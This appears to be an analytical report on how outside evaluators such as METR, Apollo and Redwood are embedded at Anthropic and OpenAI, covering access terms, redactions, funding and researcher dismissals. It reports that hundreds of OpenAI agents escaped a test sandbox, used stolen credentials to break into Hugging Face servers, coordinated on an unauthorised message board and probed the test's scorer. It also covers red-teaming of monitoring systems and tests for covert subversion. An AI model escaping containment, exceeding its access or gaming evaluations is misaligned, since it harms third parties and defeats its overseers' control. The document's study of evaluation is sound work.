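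New York's law on frontier AI, which also takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to register with the state. The bill text published by the New York State Senate gives this work to an office within the Department of Financial Services. Officials will have a list of companies to question, including any that have released nothing recently. But the list won't show which models each company has, how powerful they are, or what its staff use them for.

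A state could close more of the gap by making developers register each large training run when it starts, whether or not they plan to release the model. Officials could check the register against records from the companies that supply the computing power. Illinois could do part of this without a new law, because from 2028 its auditors will be able to ask for the records they reasonably need. Those should include a full list of the models in use inside the company, which the auditors can use to check whether the summaries left any out.

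## Anthropic and OpenAI: outside evaluators working inside the developer

The auditors that Illinois requires won't start work until 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices in 2026, though no law required it. These evaluators can see internal models and records that ordinary testers never see. But each company chose its own evaluators and negotiated with them over how much they could see and publish.

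### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well a large group of agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they escaped the test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data. They were looking for information for a task, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says it took another four days to find that its agents had probably done it.

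OpenAI then let METR investigate. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the opening of their report, reposted by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying more to learn how the test's scorer worked than to steal the answers.

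The investigators, who gave the public a second account of the attack, mostly studied the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI controlled how long they could stay. It had planned for two days, then invited them back twice to look at more data. They couldn't question the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to its own researchers too. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

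### Two pledges and an accord

On 12 September Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. The first step of his plan was to have independent evaluators work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do this too, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. CNBC (2026) reports that President Trump encouraged companies in the accord to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". He called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Nobody had yet settled how much the evaluators would see, who would pay them or whom they would report to.

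A company could keep the accord's promise without keeping Altman's. For example, an auditor who reads a few documents and talks to two managers is independent and external, but has far less access than an employee.

### A trial run at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried the idea on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Reuters reported that OpenAI employees accompanied them on site and that the researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises.

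METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected the safeguards it was using, but the researchers haven't verified the fixes. OpenAI was also expanding the system at the time, and the researchers tested it only as it stood on or before 21 July.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the evaluators said the pilot wasn't meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public. A detailed list of vulnerabilities would help an attacker, so some secrecy made sense, but readers couldn't tell whether the summary left out a serious finding. METR and Redwood said they expected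 more transparency in future work.

METR had done something similar at Anthropic in March. One of METR's employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. In both cases, outsiders who could attack the real safeguards found flaws that the developer's staff had apparently missed.

### Anthropic's terms with METR

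On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

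Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share details that matter enough, after internal approval. To prevent leaks, the team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

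Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

Anthropic had wanted more control than the announced terms gave it. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff and timely publication.

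Anthropic's other evaluators get less. The company is setting up three levels of access:

1. Evaluators carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. They see more and can publish without approval, apart from redactions that they can challenge in public.
3. They have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the second level.

Only METR is known to be at the third level. SecureBio is at the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic announced in September that it would embed staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business. In October it said its partnerships other than the one with METR were early and had more limited access and publication rights.

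### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests AI models for deception) and Goodfire (which analyses what happens inside a model as it works). Depending on the assignment, these organisations can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

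Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that quotes the terms at length, lists four claims Apollo will check. They concern subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

- OpenAI's training didn't give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, don't bring it out.
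- Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The evidence for the third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose models have attempted subversion four times. If OpenAI's monitoring catches half of all attempts, there is a 6% chance that it missed all four. If it catches one in ten, the chance is 66%, and a clean record would be weak evidence. Apollo plans to cover both claims in the same report, along with the tests, and to write a separate report on training.

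METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and examine checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring system. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. Helping a developer fix its models is useful, but it is a different job from telling outsiders whether the models are safe.

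| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion | Goodfire: training runs. METR: one training run, then monitoring. Transluce: alignment tests |
| Duration | Not reported | Four months | Not reported |
| Records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with three exclusions | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | What each assignment needs |
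| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees OpenAI has approved; others only once OpenAI knows | Varies |
| Who pays | METR uses its own funds | Not reported | METR takes no payment; not reported for the others |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect | Confidential information |
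| Power to delay a release | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### What an employee can tell Apollo

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned, for example, that a manager had switched off part of the monitoring during a busy week, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish that evidence. If the logs were missing, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest formally that the engineer was right. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

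The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can misremember or repeat rumours. Apollo's right to report a refusal also makes it harder for OpenAI to hide a true story. But readers would have to guess what the refusal meant. Suppose 80% of the damaging things that employees tell Apollo are true, and OpenAI confirms half of the true ones and none of the false ones. A statement that OpenAI refuses to confirm is then about 67% likely to be true, so readers would have good reason to worry without knowing what the employee had said.

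If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. This will probably deter an engineer who wants to complain about a manager. Boeing's delegates had a similar problem when they could reach the FAA's specialists only through company managers. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can request statements about things they learn informally.

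### Is this employee-like access?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge.

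OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models most important for checking the company's safety claims.

The critics are right about the pledge. Employees don't normally need approval to discuss work with a colleague, and Anthropic had announced terms much closer to employee-like access a month earlier. The lack of industry standards may explain why OpenAI started cautiously, but there were also none when Altman made the promise in September.

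A narrow assignment can still produce good evidence. Apollo could show that one of its four claims is false, whereas a team with a whole company to examine might never finish. But an evaluator studying one training run has no reason to look at the others. Someone studying OpenAI's largest run might never have opened the logs that recorded the Medicare break-in.

### What METR has published about Anthropic

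METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports for more than a year. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of a similar report on Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI that automates research. Both 2026 reviews also assessed changes Anthropic was making to its report.

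The terms varied a great deal, even within one autumn:

| Publication | What METR had | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Opus 5.5 before release, 22 September | Included ten business days of access through an API | Review and edit it; METR signed off on the result |
| Review of the risk report's section on misalignment, 20 October | Anthropic's internal version of the report and nothing else | Veto or redact it; Anthropic made no redactions |
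| Assessment of how much AI is speeding up research, 5 November | About 11 weeks of internal data, and staff interviews | Redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |

The first row comes from METR (2026). The second comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. The third comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

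Anthropic could have blocked the October review entirely but removed nothing. In November it had less power but redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, probably because METR had seen far more secrets by then. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness, since a company that shows an evaluator nothing sensitive has nothing to redact.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of unreleased models make the acceleration much harder to dismiss. Someone who looked only at released models could still believe the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.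 He also writes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so the evaluators seem to have changed their minds because of the private data.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. Both reasons are plausible, and either could justify the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how much of the redacting protected the public rather than Anthropic's lead.

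METR was able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Unlike readers of the summary of OpenAI's pilot, METR's readers know that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerned. But they have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence means, and METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its staff disagreed about some of the estimates.

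METR published a second review the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

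McCandlish said all this work began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. The November reports therefore show what evaluators can find with deep access, but they are not a test of the new terms. OpenAI's evaluators had not yet reported when the company announced its agreements with them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

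Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said nobody explained what he had done wrong or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes their posts. The three researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

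OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what their letter covered. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was still committed to embedding outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which the company declined to debate individual cases.

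Neither account settles what happened. OpenAI hasn't said what information the three mishandled, and the three may not have told the public everything OpenAI knows. A company does need to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets.

The dismissals could discourage other employees whichever account is true, because OpenAI didn't specify in its public statement which kind of contact went too far. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes his version of events.

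A small change in employees' willingness to talk can have a large effect on what an evaluator learns. Suppose 20 employees know that a safety test failed and that the company left it out of a report. If each has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator, the evaluator has an 88% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each employee's chance to 1%, the evaluator's chance falls to 18%. Documents can sometimes reveal the omission instead, but the evaluator has to know which ones to ask for.

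A developer that wants its evaluators to succeed could publish a list of what employees may discuss with them and promise in writing not to punish anyone who stays within it. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues does part of this, but it hasn't yet been tested by an employee telling METR something that embarrasses the company.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations and relies on donations. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It took no money from OpenAI for its Hugging Face report, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. This removes the problem that made Gujarat's auditors lenient, since METR can't lose a fee by reporting something unwelcome.

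METR accepts free model access and tokens from developers for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Tokens are the units developers use to measure and charge for a model's work. METR estimated that it had used about $400,000 worth of tokens in the Hugging Face investigation, at OpenAI's expense, mostly to have AI read transcripts that people didn't have time to read in six days. METR could afford to buy tokens for a public model, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased one.

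METR's work is limited more by staff than by money. It has fewer than 50 full-time employees, so the team of six at Anthropic takes up at least 12% of its staff. It would have to grow considerably to place a similar team at every frontier developer.

Accenture is a different kind of evaluator, a large commercial firm that Anthropic pays directly. Anthropic said that the work was urgent and no settled funding system existed, and that in the long term the money should come from a common pool or from governments. Yet its own requirements for evaluators, as Clubic describes them, include financial independence from the company. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, which a small evaluator might not be. But a consulting firm may also hope to sell a developer other services, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron.

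Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence involves more than the fee, because an auditor also has to consider whether it will stop getting work after an unfavourable report. Goodfire could have gained more than a contract. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

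People also move between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and helped write its October review, used to work at OpenAI. Someone who has worked at a developer knows where to look for problems, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired by one has a reason to stay on good terms with it. California's new registry law will stop auditors from taking a job with a client during an audit, but not afterwards. The reported terms at Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention a waiting period.

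The companies fear that evaluators who have worked inside could take secrets to a rival. METR says the security measures it uses to reassure them include outside advice and at least one audit a year (METR, 2026). In August, it also disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators become more attractive targets as they learn more secrets, which gives developers a legitimate reason to limit access, though they could also use it as an excuse.

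Above all, evaluators depend on the developer's permission to return. METR's record suggests this dependence hasn't silenced it. METR reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI signed another agreement with it less than three months later. While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR said the company might have crossed its own warning threshold. But published reports can't show which criticisms an evaluator softened to keep its access, or which evaluators a developer never invited because it expected them to be harsher.

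### Finding a problem and stopping a release

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It admits that the comparison isn't perfect. One important difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does. If METR's team decided that a model was too dangerous to release, it could tell Anthropic's managers and then publish its reasons, but Anthropic would still decide whether to release the model.

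Anthropic wrote the threshold for automated research. METR examined the evidence and thought the company might have crossed it, but Anthropic will judge whether it has. METR's pre-release work on Opus 5.5 had even less bearing on the decision, because METR wasn't trying to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

A critical report can still put pressure on a developer, because customers, investors and officials can read it. A developer that ignores the report will also have trouble claiming later that it didn't know. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. An evaluator's findings could help in a case like that, which may make developers more careful about what they let evaluators write down.

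Publicity takes time to work, however. Apollo's four months under its agreement with OpenAI will run until about mid-March 2027 if they began when OpenAI announced it. By 4 December 2026 Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, was already comparing OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its rivals. Apollo may find that OpenAI's safeguards would have missed a model working against its developer, but by then customers will have been using GPT-6.2 Astra for months.
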